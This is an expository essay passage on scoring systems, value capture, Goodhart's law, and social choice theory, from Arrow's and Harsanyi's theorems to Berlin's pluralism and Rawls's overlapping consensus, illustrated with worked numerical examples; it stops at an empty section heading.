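Yale could stop sending data, but it couldn't leave the list. Nothing much happens to someone who quits a game, but an employee who ignores their targets may lose their job, as Nguyen explains in 99% Invisible's *The Score*. His book *The Score* (January 2026) is largely about this difference between games and institutions. In it, he asks why scoring systems are so enjoyable in games and so deadening at work.

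Nguyen describes his own case in an extract from the book, *What's Lost When We Trade Play For Metrics And Optimization*. He went into philosophy to ask whether morality was objective and whether beauty was real, then discovered two websites that ranked departments and journals by prestige. Articles on narrow technical questions did best, so he wrote those for years and came to find his work joyless. He also quotes a pastor whose church ranked its clergy by monthly baptisms. The pastor found himself writing popular sermons to move up the list and thinking less about his congregation's spiritual growth.

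In *Thi Nguyen on gamification, scoring systems, and value capture* (Tanner Humanities Center, 2026), Nguyen now treats the freedom to opt out as the main difference between a harmless score and a harmful one. This is hard to reconcile with his examples, since John and Shelley could have taken off their Fitbits and Nguyen himself stresses that nobody forced philosophers to use the websites. Compulsion explains why people obey a score they dislike, but it doesn't explain why they come to like it.

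In *Playing Somebody Else's Game*, a warm review of the book, Jared Henderson instead argues that metrics drain the meaning from an activity because they replace goals we chose with goals that others set. But his own example of a good game is Catan, whose designer decided that the first player to reach ten points wins, so the source of a goal can't be the whole problem. A more promising explanation combines two of Nguyen's points, that Catan players can stop caring about the points when they go home and that the points were never supposed to represent anything richer.

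### When a measure stops tracking its target

A measure can also become misleading without changing anyone's values. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. People now apply "Goodhart's law" to any proxy that becomes less reliable once rewards or punishments depend on it.

Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to divide between skills that are tested, such as spelling, and skills that aren't, such as building an argument. If she spends h hours on either kind, her pupils gain 20√h points of learning in it, so each extra hour helps less than the one before. She values both kinds equally, so she spends five hours on each.

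The school then introduces a bonus for test results. For every point on the test, the bonus is worth as much to her as two points of learning. A tested point now counts for three in her decision and an untested point for one, so she maximises

3 × 20√h + 20√(10 − h)

This is highest when h is 9.

| | Hours on tested skills | Hours on untested skills | Tested learning | Untested learning | Total learning |
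|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | 5 | 5 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 89.4 |
| After the bonus | 9 | 1 | 60 | 20 | 80 |

The bonus raises the teacher's test results by a third but reduces her pupils' total learning by a tenth. The test also becomes a worse guide to who teaches well. Suppose a colleague achieves 10% more in every hour but ignores the bonus and keeps splitting his hours equally. His pupils score 49 on the test and gain 98 points in total. Before the bonus, the test correctly ranked him above her, but now it ranks him below.

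The teacher still cares about both skills equally and would return to five hours each if the bonus ended. If she came to believe that the purpose of school was spelling, and kept teaching it for nine hours without the bonus, that would be value capture. Capture can also happen when a proxy works well. John and Shelley missed the opera even though their Fitbits may have counted their steps accurately and the walking may have kept them fit.

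The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs like the teacher's in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In one version of their model, an employer can measure one task, imperfectly, but not another. The best rate of bonus for the measured task is

(B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + R)

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more work on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The number k is how much unmeasured work the employee gives up for each extra unit of measured work. R allows for risk, and is larger when the measure is noisier or the employee dislikes uncertain pay more.

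The teacher has a fixed ten hours, so every hour she adds to tested skills comes out of untested ones, and k is 1. When she spends five hours on each, an extra hour is equally valuable on either, so B₁ equals B₂ and the best bonus is zero. If a bonus persuaded her to work longer, so that each extra hour on tested skills took only half an hour from the others, k would be 0.5 and a modest bonus would be worth paying. These results assume that she would do useful work for a flat salary. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested dividing up jobs so that easily measured tasks don't crowd out the rest.

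The employer in this model has a single objective and no doubts about it, so Goodhart's law is a problem even for people who accept that everything valuable can be added up.

Field trials suggest that the harm from rewarding a score depends on the circumstances. In *Teacher Incentives* (2010), Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer studied Kenyan primary schools that offered teachers prizes for exam results. Teachers held more exam-preparation sessions but did not attend more often or set more homework. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes but not on others. Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman found better results in India (*Teacher Performance Pay*, 2011). After two years of bonuses based on mathematics and language scores, pupils did better in those subjects and also in science and social studies. Teachers need not neglect one task to improve another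 if they have spare time in their working day, or if the tested subjects help pupils learn the others.

### What counting does to walking and reading

People who count their own steps usually don't do it for an employer, so self-tracking helps separate the effect of measurement from the effect of reward. In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016), Jordan Etkin reported six experiments on activities such as colouring, walking and reading. People did more when they had a measure of their output, but they tended to enjoy the activity less and could be less likely to continue afterwards. Etkin concluded that measurement drew their attention to output and made enjoyable activities feel like work.

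This supports part of Nguyen's story, but a person can enjoy a walk less without caring more about steps than about health or friends. These activities were also brief compared with years of wearing a tracker. Charlotte Kerner and Victoria Goodyear followed about 100 pupils aged 13 and 14 who wore Fitbits for eight weeks (*The Motivational Impact of Wearable Healthy Lifestyle Technologies*, 2017). By the end, the pupils were less motivated to exercise for its own sake. There was no comparison group, so this may have happened because the novelty of the project wore off.

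Activity trackers get people to move more. In *Effectiveness of wearable activity trackers to increase physical activity and improve health* (2022), Ty Ferguson and colleagues combined 39 systematic reviews covering about 164,000 participants. They estimated that trackers added about 1,800 steps a day and reduced weight by about a kilogram. But in a large trial, John Jakicic and colleagues (2016) put 471 young adults on a two-year weight-loss programme and gave half of them a wearable device. Those with the device lost only 3.5 kg on average, compared with 5.9 kg for the rest. The rest recorded their exercise on a website, so the trial compared two ways of tracking and doesn't show that people should avoid measuring altogether.

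Octavia Zahrt and colleagues (2023) gave 162 adults watches that counted steps, and secretly reduced the displayed count by 40% for some of them. Compared with people who saw accurate counts, these participants had lower self-esteem and worse moods, and their blood pressure rose. They were judging themselves partly by the displayed count. This doesn't establish value capture, because they may have been worried about how little they seemed to be walking rather than about the count itself. A direct test would need to measure what people will give up for a higher count, such as dinner with a friend.

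### When a crude score helps

In *The Value of Value Capture* (2021), Michael Ridge argues that a simplified value can improve someone's life even when it is false. He imagines a woman who would ideally drink in moderation but is at high risk of alcoholism. Any single drink is almost harmless, so she can always find a good reason to have one.

Suppose a drink is worth 1 to her on the evening she has it, and takes 0.01 from each of the next 200 evenings. Whatever she does on other evenings, tonight will go better with a drink. But if she drinks every evening, earlier drinks will eventually take 2 from each evening, while that evening's drink adds only 1. Ridge compares her successive selves to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so.

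The belief that she must never drink would protect her. Ridge admits that it is false, because an occasional glass would do her more good than harm. But he distinguishes values that are false from values that make life go worse, and thinks Nguyen moves too quickly from one to the other. Apps can help maintain a useful false belief like hers. One called Nomo counts time sober to the minute and awards a chip at each milestone.

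In the numerical example, she could also protect herself with a true belief. Each drink does her 2 units of harm in total and 1 of good, so she would refuse it if she cared about later evenings as much as tonight. The cruder rule is useful because people facing temptation often care more about tonight. Nguyen might call it the controlled use of a proxy, since she adopts it for the sake of her health. But it works only if she doesn't reconsider it whenever someone offers her wine, so she would do better to review it once a year with a doctor. Ridge also warns that some evidence suggests people who believe a single drink means ruin may start binge drinking after one lapse, so a milder rule, that a drink is never worth the risk, might be safer.

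Scores can also expose failure that experts' judgement has hidden. In the early 1990s Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, collected figures on deaths after children's heart surgery because he feared that the unit was performing badly. A public inquiry concluded in 2001 that 30 to 35 more babies had died there between 1991 and 1995 than would be expected in a typical unit. Measures can reveal favouritism too. Nancy Hopkins, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measured laboratory space and found that women had less than men. Bolsin and Hopkins found these problems without a complete account of what makes surgery or science good.

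The same kind of figure can become less useful once careers depend on it. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) studied New York and Pennsylvania after both states published death rates for heart surgery, and found that providers avoided sicker patients, whose health suffered. 99% Invisible reports a similar story from Nguyen about the New York police, in which clear figures on arrests and solved cases first exposed bias and corruption. Officers then learned, he says, to discourage people from reporting crimes and to issue speeding tickets, which opened and closed a case at once. Nguyen admits that he learned this from the television drama *The Wire*, so the heart-surgery study is better evidence.

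Groups can drop aims that are hard to measure even when they choose their own targets. Nguyen describes, in slightly fictionalised form, a campaign to defend the humanities at his university. The staff settled on targets of 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He would also have liked to hire creative people with unusual interests, but nobody could think of a way to track that over several years with a changing group of representatives. Nobody imposed the targets on the staff, but they kept only the aims that everyone could understand and count. Nguyen calls this "value swamping".

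Nguyen thinks this drawback is acceptable for cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates, where millions of people must act together, but not for fitness or music, where they needn't. He proposes "value federalism", under which people would settle some values nationally and leave others to a town, a family or one person. Even where a shared target makes sense, someone needs the authority to change it. The humanities staff could keep their 5% as a controlled proxy if they met every few years to check whether the new posts were helping, and were willing to drop the figure if they weren't.

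## Combining many people's aims into one ranking

The staff at Nguyen's university ended up with aims that all of them could count. People who want to keep their different aims need another way to decide together, and the obvious one is to vote. A majority vote works well between two options, but with three it may produce no ranking, even if every voter ranks the options consistently.

### Three councillors and a vacant site

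Three councillors are deciding what to build on a vacant site.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | Library | Pool | Clinic |
| George | Pool | Clinic | Library |
| Hana | Clinic | Library | Pool |

Farah and Hana prefer the library to the pool. Farah and George prefer the pool to the clinic. George and Hana prefer the clinic to the library. The majority's preferences therefore run in a circle, although each councillor can rank the three options from best to worst. The council has no best option, because whatever it builds, two of the three councillors would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this problem in 1785.

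When there is a circle, the order of voting can decide the result. If the council first votes on the library against the pool, the library wins and then loses to the clinic. If it starts with the library against the clinic, the clinic wins and then loses to the pool. Whichever proposal the chair holds back until the second vote will win.

Three people can rank three options in 216 ways without ties, and 12 of those produce a circle. If every combination were equally likely, circles would become more common with more voters and more options. But real voters' rankings are not spread evenly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that even small departures from a uniform spread can make circles much rarer.

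### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better than majority voting at combining everybody's rankings of the options into a single social ranking. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) he set out conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. Later writers usually state them as five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
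| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every possible combination of complete and transitive rankings |
| Social ordering | The result is itself complete and transitive, though it may include ties |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers X to Y, society ranks X above Y |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Society's ranking of X and Y depends on how each person ranks X against Y, and not on how they rank anything else |
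| Non-dictatorship | There is nobody whose preference for one option over another always becomes society's, whatever the others prefer |

Arrow proved that if there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting meets all of them except social ordering.

The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a voter's ranking, violates independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) has an example with three voters and four options, which score 4, 3, 2 and 1 points from first place to last. One voter ranks them A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 points and A wins. This violates independence because the group's ranking of A and B has changed even though every voter still ranks those two in the same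 order. It also means the first voter can make their favourite, A, win by lying about B. When critics pointed out this problem, Jean-Charles de Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was for honest people.

### How the proof works

In *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, D'Antoni (2024) proves Arrow's theorem by showing how to construct a cycle for every rule except dictatorship. The proof assumes that neither individuals nor society rank any two options as equal.

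Independence means that society's choice between X and Y depends only on who prefers which. A group "wins" on X against Y if society ranks X above Y whenever everyone in the group does and everyone else ranks Y above X. A group that wins on one pair of options wins on every pair. Suppose a group wins on X against Y, its members rank the options X, Y, Z, and everyone else ranks them Y, Z, X. Society puts X above Y because the group wins, and Y above Z because everyone agrees. It must then put X above Z by transitivity. Only the group prefers X to Z, so by independence it wins on that pair too. Similar steps cover the other pairs. Society has no ties, so if a group doesn't win, the people outside it do.

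Now take a winning group that contains no smaller winning group. Suppose it has at least two members, and split it into two parts, G and H. Call everyone else R, and give them these rankings:

| Part | Ranking |
|---|---|
| G | X, Y, Z |
| H | Z, X, Y |
| R | Y, Z, X |

Society puts X above Y because G and H win together. Only H prefers Z to Y, and H can't win alone, so society puts Y above Z. Only G prefers X to Z, and G can't win alone either, so society puts Z above X. These three preferences form a circle, which a social ordering can't contain. Under majority rule with three voters, any two voters win together but neither wins alone, and the table then has the same pattern as the councillors' rankings.

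The smallest winning group must therefore be one person, who gets their way even when everyone else disagrees. If some group could defeat this person, society's ranking would again form a circle. Suppose the person ranks the options Z, X, Y, the group's members rank them Y, Z, X, and anyone else ranks them Z, Y, X. Society puts X above Y because the person wins alone, Y above Z because the group wins, and Z above X because everyone agrees. So no group can defeat this person, who is a dictator.

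### What the theorem rules out

Arrow's theorem rules out a method that is guaranteed to work whatever people prefer, but the members of a particular society may still agree. If George came to share Farah's ranking, a majority of the council would rank the library first, the pool second and the clinic third, and there would be no circle.

The political scientist William Riker went too far when he concluded from results like Arrow's that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Arrow had a good reason for requiring a rule to handle every combination of rankings, since people usually choose a voting system before they know what everyone will want. But that reason applies more to constitutions than to single decisions. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that if people's tastes changed, we would have "a new world and a new order", and the new order need not resemble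 the old one. If only people's actual rankings matter, the independence condition has no effect, because it concerns how society's preferences would compare under different sets of rankings.

James Buchanan, another economist, questioned whether a society should have a transitive ranking, since a society isn't a person. Arrow answered that transitivity stops the outcome from depending on the order in which options are compared. The chair who holds back a favourite proposal exploits that dependence. But a council can prevent this by fixing the order of voting, without claiming that the winner is best for everyone.

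The word "dictator" can also mislead. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a committee of three includes Zelig, who always adopts the opinions of whoever sits next to him. Under majority voting he is never on the losing side, so he counts as a dictator even though he only copies others. This can't happen with an unrestricted domain, because the rule must also cover cases where he disagrees with both colleagues.

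### When rankings line up

One way to avoid this problem is to give up the unrestricted domain. Suppose three bears share a pot of porridge. Papa likes it as hot as possible and Mama as cold as possible. Baby likes it warm, with hot as second choice. Warm porridge beats both hot and cold by two votes to one.

The bears' preferences are "single-peaked". They can all place the options on the same line, here from cold to hot, and each bear likes options less the further they are from its favourite in either direction. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, proved in 1948 that majority voting then never produces a circle if the number of voters is odd. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other. Any hotter option loses to it because the median voter and everyone who likes colder porridge vote against the hotter one. Any colder option loses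 in the same way.

This works only if people's preferences happen to have this shape. Suppose three voters are choosing between low, medium and high spending on state schools. The first ranks the options low, medium, high, and the second ranks them medium, high, low. The third wants excellent state schools but would otherwise pay for a private one and keep taxes down, so their ranking is high, low, medium. In majority votes, low then beats medium, medium beats high, and high beats low. Many public decisions also involve several issues at once, so people can't easily place the options on one line. When they can, they agree on what the choice is about, even if they want different things. Discussion may help people reach this kind of agreement.

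### Leaving some options unranked

A society could instead rank one option above another only when everyone agrees. This rule produces no circles, but it leaves the councillors' three proposals unranked. The woman with several utility functions had a similar problem, because she could rank two jobs only if all her functions agreed. It is a much bigger problem for a society, because a single objector can prevent it from ranking two options, and the more members it has, the more likely it is that someone will object.

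Calling the unranked options tied doesn't help. Suppose one person ranks three options A, C, B and another ranks them B, A, C. They disagree about A and B, and about B and C, so B would be tied with both A and C, even though both people prefer A to C. The small improvement argument about the lawyer and the clarinettist has the same structure. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that if society must compare every pair but its ties need not be transitive, Arrow's other conditions lead to an oligarchy. This is a group whose preferences society adopts whenever all its members agree, and each member can block any social preference they oppose.

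Respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with respecting individual rights. Amartya Sen imagined two men, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book, society should rank Lewd reading it above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the ranking goes in a circle. Some writers reply that Sen misdescribed rights, which let people act as they choose and don't determine how society ranks the results. On this view, rights are constraints, like Ana's promise, and don't have to fit into the social ranking.

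### Asking how much people gain

Rankings leave out a lot that seems relevant. Suppose Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and somebody proposes moving a little money from Peter to Paul. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. Now suppose instead that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. Paul is still in favour and Peter is still against, so the rankings are the same whether the money goes from rich to poor or from poor to rich.

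Sen extended Arrow's framework to include information about how well off people would be. He proved that Arrow's theorem still holds if we can measure the strength of each person's preferences but can't compare one person with another. The type of comparison determines which rules are possible. If we can tell who is worse off, society can use maximin, which picks the option whose worst-off person does best. It can choose the option with the greatest total well-being if we can compare one person's gains with another's losses.

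These rules can conflict. If one policy gives two people 9 and 2, and another gives them 5 and 4, the first has the higher total but the second is better for whoever is worse off. Better information therefore makes a social ranking possible, but it does not determine which ranking to use.

Voters can also provide more information by grading the options. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed ranking options by their median grade, so an option with grades of A, B, B, E and E would get a B. An option's grade depends only on the grades voters give it, and ranking options by grade can't produce a cycle. But the voters must mean the same thing by an A. If one voter calls most proposals excellent and another calls almost none excellent, comparing their grades raises the same difficulty as comparing their gains. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem doesn't cover this kind of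 voting.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Bentham told his readers to add up everyone's pleasures and pains, but gave no argument for adding them rather than combining them in some other way. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that later utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick also took adding for granted. The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

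Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its conditions precisely:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Society's ranking satisfies them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for society. If it is also better for someone, it is better for society.

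Harsanyi's theorem is that society then maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where every weight can be a positive number.

A two-person case shows why adding utilities is the only possibility. We can set the utility scales so that doing nothing has a utility of 0 for Priya, Tom and society. Let F(a, b) be society's utility for an outcome worth a to Priya and b to Tom. This utility depends only on a and b, because society must be indifferent between two options whenever both people are.

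Consider a coin toss between an outcome worth (a, b) and doing nothing. It has an expected utility of a/2 for Priya and b/2 for Tom. So does a coin toss between an outcome worth (a, 0) and one worth (0, b). Both people find the tosses equally good, so society must too:

½F(a, b) = ½F(a, 0) + ½F(0, b)

It follows that F(a, b) = F(a, 0) + F(0, b), so society's utility is the sum of one part that depends only on Priya's utility and another that depends only on Tom's. Varying the chances in the same way shows that each part is proportional to that person's utility. This sketch assumes that outcomes with all these values exist, but the full proof doesn't need that assumption.

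Harsanyi had another argument for the same conclusion. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society, and who would rationally choose whatever gives the highest average utility. John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but thought that people who didn't know their place in society would protect themselves against the worst one, which leads to maximin. This rule is much more cautious than standard decision theory, which Harsanyi's observer follows.

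### Why the weights matter

Suppose the council can pay for either an evening bus or longer library hours. The table gives Priya's and Tom's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

| | Evening bus | Library hours |
|---|---|---|
| Priya | 6 | 2 |
| Tom | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 6 |
| Total with Tom's utilities doubled | 8 | 10 |

The bus has the higher total. But doubling Tom's utilities, like rescaling Maya's, changes none of his preferences, and the library then wins.

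Choosing the bus gives Priya 4 more units of utility and Tom 3 fewer, so it is better if her weight is more than three-quarters of his. The theorem shows that a society meeting the conditions has some weights, but not that those weights are right. Weymark therefore describes Harsanyi's rules as "weighted utilitarian" in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). To count everyone equally, the council must first decide what makes a unit of Tom's utility equal to a unit of Priya's.

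A society could set everyone's worst option at 0 and best at 1, as Pettigrew considered doing for a person's different selves. But someone with modest tastes might be delighted with cheap food while someone else is satisfied only by caviar, and treating those two satisfactions as equal isn't obviously fair. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, proposes using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice as the unit, an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. This unit doesn't depend on anyone's choices between gambles, but it gives more weight to people who can notice finer differences, which needs its own moral defence.

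Many economists have refused to compare one person's gain with another's because they can't observe which is larger. Yet people often make rough comparisons, as when a passenger gives up a seat to someone on crutches. A rough comparison would settle the council's choice if Tom barely cared about the library and Priya couldn't get home from work without the bus, but not if their gains seemed about equal.

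### Whether these utilities measure welfare

Sen and Weymark accept Harsanyi's mathematics but deny that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to maximise total welfare, whereas von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe choices under risk and could differ from welfare. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare, because people are cautious about risking it. One policy gives two people welfare of 81 and 1, and another gives each of them 36. A classical utilitarian would choose the first policy because it has more total welfare, 82 against 72, but Harsanyi's sum of utilities would favour the more equal policy, 12 against 10.

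Greaves replies that this assumes welfare already has an exact scale, and she considers the dispute a minor one about words. Bentham and Mill could say that one life was better for someone than another, but their use of the word "welfare" didn't settle whether an improvement from 36 to 49 was larger than one from 1 to 9. If so, Harsanyi gave a vague word a precise meaning and then proved something about it, rather than confusing welfare with something else.

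This is a good reply to anyone who can't say how else to measure welfare. It is less effective against someone like Ng, who proposes another method, because we then have to decide which scale society should add up. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark granted that John Broome and Mathias Risse, in defending Harsanyi, had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but their defence still did not convince him.

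### Fair chances

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the requirement that society satisfy the independence axiom. Suppose the council has one flat to let, and Priya and Tom need it equally. Getting the flat is worth 1 to either of them and not getting it is worth 0. Giving it to either one produces a total utility of 1. Tossing a coin gives each of them an expected utility of ½, which also adds up to 1. Harsanyi's society is therefore indifferent between tossing the coin and handing Priya the flat, although most people think the coin is fairer.

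Defenders of the theorem can answer that fairness belongs in the description of the outcome. If Tom loses a fair toss, he has no complaint, but if the council just picks Priya, he is treated unfairly as well as losing the flat. The options then have different totals, and society can prefer the coin without violating independence. This is the same argument Maurice made about his holidays, and it has the same drawback, that somebody must judge which differences are worth counting, though here that judgement seems easy to defend.

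The reply also avoids an endless series of coin tosses. If a toss were always better than giving the flat to someone outright, the council should toss again after the coin had favoured Priya, and it would never let the flat. It can stop after one toss only if it counts the fact that Tom has had his chance.

Equality causes a similar problem for the condition about unanimous preferences. One coin toss might give flats to both Priya and Tom or to neither, while another gives a flat to only one of them. Each person has a 50% chance of a flat either way, so Harsanyi's conditions make the two tosses equally good. Someone who values equality in itself will prefer the first, because it can't leave one person better off than the other. Greaves accepts that such a person has a principled reason to reject the condition. Counting inequality as a loss to whoever ends up without a flat would rescue the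 condition, but that person might not feel any worse for knowing that the other got one.

### When people disagree about the facts

Priya and Tom agree that the coin is fair. Harsanyi's theorem applies only to lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts, as they do here. On most public questions, people disagree about what will happen as well as about what they want.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Suppose winning is worth 1 to either man, losing −5 and not fighting 0. If each thinks he has a 90% chance of winning, his expected utility from fighting is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so they unanimously prefer to fight. But whoever wins, their total utility will be 1 − 5 = −4, compared with 0 if they don't fight.

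A society that gave the men's interests equal weight would therefore reject the duel, whatever it believed about their skill. A society using a single set of probabilities could approve the duel only if it gave one man's interests more than five times the weight of the other's and thought that man likely to win. The economist Philippe Mongin proved a general result in 1995. Roughly, if people's beliefs and values both differ enough, a society that maximises expected utility can respect every preference they all share only by adopting one person's beliefs and values as its own.

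One response is to respect unanimity only when it doesn't depend on conflicting beliefs. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler showed in 2004 that society can use a weighted sum of people's utilities and an average of their beliefs if it must follow unanimous preferences only between gambles whose chances everyone agrees on. This approach keeps Harsanyi's sum, but society may reject something that everybody wants.

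That seems right for the duel but is more troubling in politics. Shopkeepers might support a new road because they expect it to bring traffic into town, and residents because they expect it to take traffic away. At least one group is wrong, so their agreement is poor evidence that the road will do good. But an official who cancelled it for that reason would be overruling everyone, perhaps based on a forecast no better than theirs.

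### One mind with several values

Arrow's theorem also applies when one person ranks the same options by different standards and tries to combine the rankings. Kenneth May made this point in 1954, after asking 62 students to choose between possible marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen had circular preferences, as they would if they chose whichever partner was better on two of the three counts.

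Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, develop the idea into a general theory. They argue that people have no universal scale of value and compare options only by particular standards, such as how good a candidate is at teaching or at research. If these standards have no common measure, knowing how far one option beats another on each standard doesn't help people combine the standards, so they may as well use ranks. Walasek and Brown illustrate this by ranking three flats, with 1 as the best rank.

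| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rent | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Size | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Flat 1 beats flat 2 on location and size, flat 2 beats flat 3 on location and rent, and flat 3 beats flat 1 on rent and size. No flat beats both of the others on most criteria, so the tenant has the same problem as the council.

Adding up the ranks, as the Borda count does, avoids the circle but violates independence. In another of Walasek and Brown's examples, three flats are ranked on seven features. Their ranks add up to 13, 14 and 15, so flat 1, with the lowest total, is best. If somebody else takes flat 2, re-ranking the other two gives totals of 11 for flat 1 and 10 for flat 3, so flat 3 is now best. Walasek and Brown conclude that incommensurable values make circles and reversals unavoidable.

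The conclusion is too strong as a description of how people choose. Choosing by ranks can produce circular preferences, but only when the options fit certain patterns, and Regenwetter and colleagues found much less evidence of such preferences than psychologists had supposed. Ranks also discard information that people seem to use. A tenant might accept a slightly longer commute to save £300 a month but refuse a much longer one to save £5, though the ranks are the same in both cases.

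Walasek and Brown consider a similar objection from the psychologist Jonathan Baron. A pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection would readily accept a treatment that raised her risk of miscarriage by 1 in 100,000, which suggests that she can weigh the two risks. They answer that she might be following a simple rule, such as putting her own survival first. But under that rule, she would also accept a large risk of miscarriage for a tiny gain in her own safety. If her choice changed with the size of the risks, she would be doing more than ranking one aim above the other.

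Arrow's conditions also apply less well to a mind than to an electorate. The philosopher Susan Hurley pointed out that a voter can change their mind about the options, but a standard such as low rent can rank a given set of flats in only one way. A rule for combining one person's values therefore doesn't have to handle every possible set of rankings of the same flats. But a tenant who keeps looking will see new flats, whose rents, locations and sizes may form almost any pattern, so the rule may still have to handle almost any set of rankings.

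Non-dictatorship is even less compelling when one person is weighing several criteria. Voters can object if one of them always gets their way, but nobody is wronged when a tenant always puts location first and uses rent only to break ties. This rule meets all Arrow's other conditions, and the only objection to it is that the tenant may care too much about rent to follow it.

The remaining difference is that one person can experience both sides of a trade-off. A tenant who takes the cheaper flat saves money but loses an hour of sun, and can judge from experience whether the exchange was worth it. When the council chooses the bus, Priya gains and Tom loses, and nobody experiences both. A person choosing for themselves may still be unable to say which of two values matters more, but they don't also have to justify the loss to somebody else.

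## Agreeing on goals without agreeing on reasons

If the council pays for the evening bus, it has to justify the choice to Tom, who wanted longer library hours. This is easier if he shares the goal behind it, such as getting people home safely from work. Arrow and Harsanyi took people's preferences as given and looked for a rule to combine them. Some philosophers have instead asked which goals people with different moral and religious beliefs could all accept, and whether it matters if their reasons differ.

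### Berlin's conflicting values

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that the things people value for their own sake often conflict, and that no formula ranks them in every case. A judge who gives a defendant exactly the sentence he deserves can't also show him mercy. Complete liberty for the strong leaves the weak unprotected, so a society must give up some liberty to get more equality. Berlin thought this loss of liberty was real, and that calling equality a higher kind of liberty only disguised it. He also thought that people who believe all good things will fit together in a perfect society can use that belief to excuse almost any cruelty in bringing that society about.

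Berlin denied that this made him a relativist. He thought there were a limited number of basic human values, and that people could understand why another culture cared about honour or piety even if they would not live by it themselves.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* notes many ambiguities in his account, including whether conflicting values can never be ranked (making them incommensurable) or merely have no ranking that holds in all circumstances. The milder claim is easier to believe, since most people would give up a little liberty to prevent a massacre. But even the milder claim leaves a government without a formula for setting its budget. Critics such as John Gray add that if liberty is only one value among many, Berlin can't explain why a society should give it special protection. Berlin answered that people need freedom because they must choose between conflicting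 values, but this won't persuade someone who believes their church has already made the right choice.

### Rawls's overlapping consensus

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, John Rawls (1987) treated such disagreement as permanent in a free society. He thought only an oppressive state could keep everyone committed to a single religion or philosophy. He therefore looked for agreement on a narrower "political conception of justice" that applies only to a society's main political, social and economic institutions. In an overlapping consensus, people with opposing views of life all support this conception, each for their own moral reasons.

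Rawls imagined a society with three groups. Religious believers support basic liberties because their faith teaches toleration. Followers of Kant or Mill support them because they value autonomy or individuality. Everyone else has no complete moral theory but thinks political values such as fairness normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

This differs from a truce like the one between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both thought that rulers should suppress heresy, so each side would tolerate the other only while too weak to win. Rawls's test is whether a group would still support the arrangement after becoming dominant. The test is good but hard to apply in advance, because a weak group has a strong incentive to promise that it would stay tolerant.

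Rawls wrote that citizens would share one important aim, that their institutions should be just, without having to agree on what makes a life good. They could pursue any way of life within the limits this aim set, so much of what they share is a constraint. Rawls's own theory of justice also ranks some values, putting equal basic liberties first, then fair equality of opportunity, then a rule that economic inequalities must benefit the worst off. In a note, he contrasted his approach with Berlin's suggestion that people balance liberty, equality and other values directly until the overall pattern seems right. Rawls hoped that starting from the idea of fair cooperation would make it clearer where the weights given to these values came from.

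People who agree on principles also need shared rules for judging evidence, or they can't tell whether their institutions meet those principles. Rawls called an agreement without such rules "worthless". He also doubted that utilitarians could join the consensus, because suppressing a few people's liberties might sometimes produce the greatest total welfare. If he was right, maximising welfare is a poor candidate for a shared goal in a plural society.

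### Settling the case and leaving the theory open

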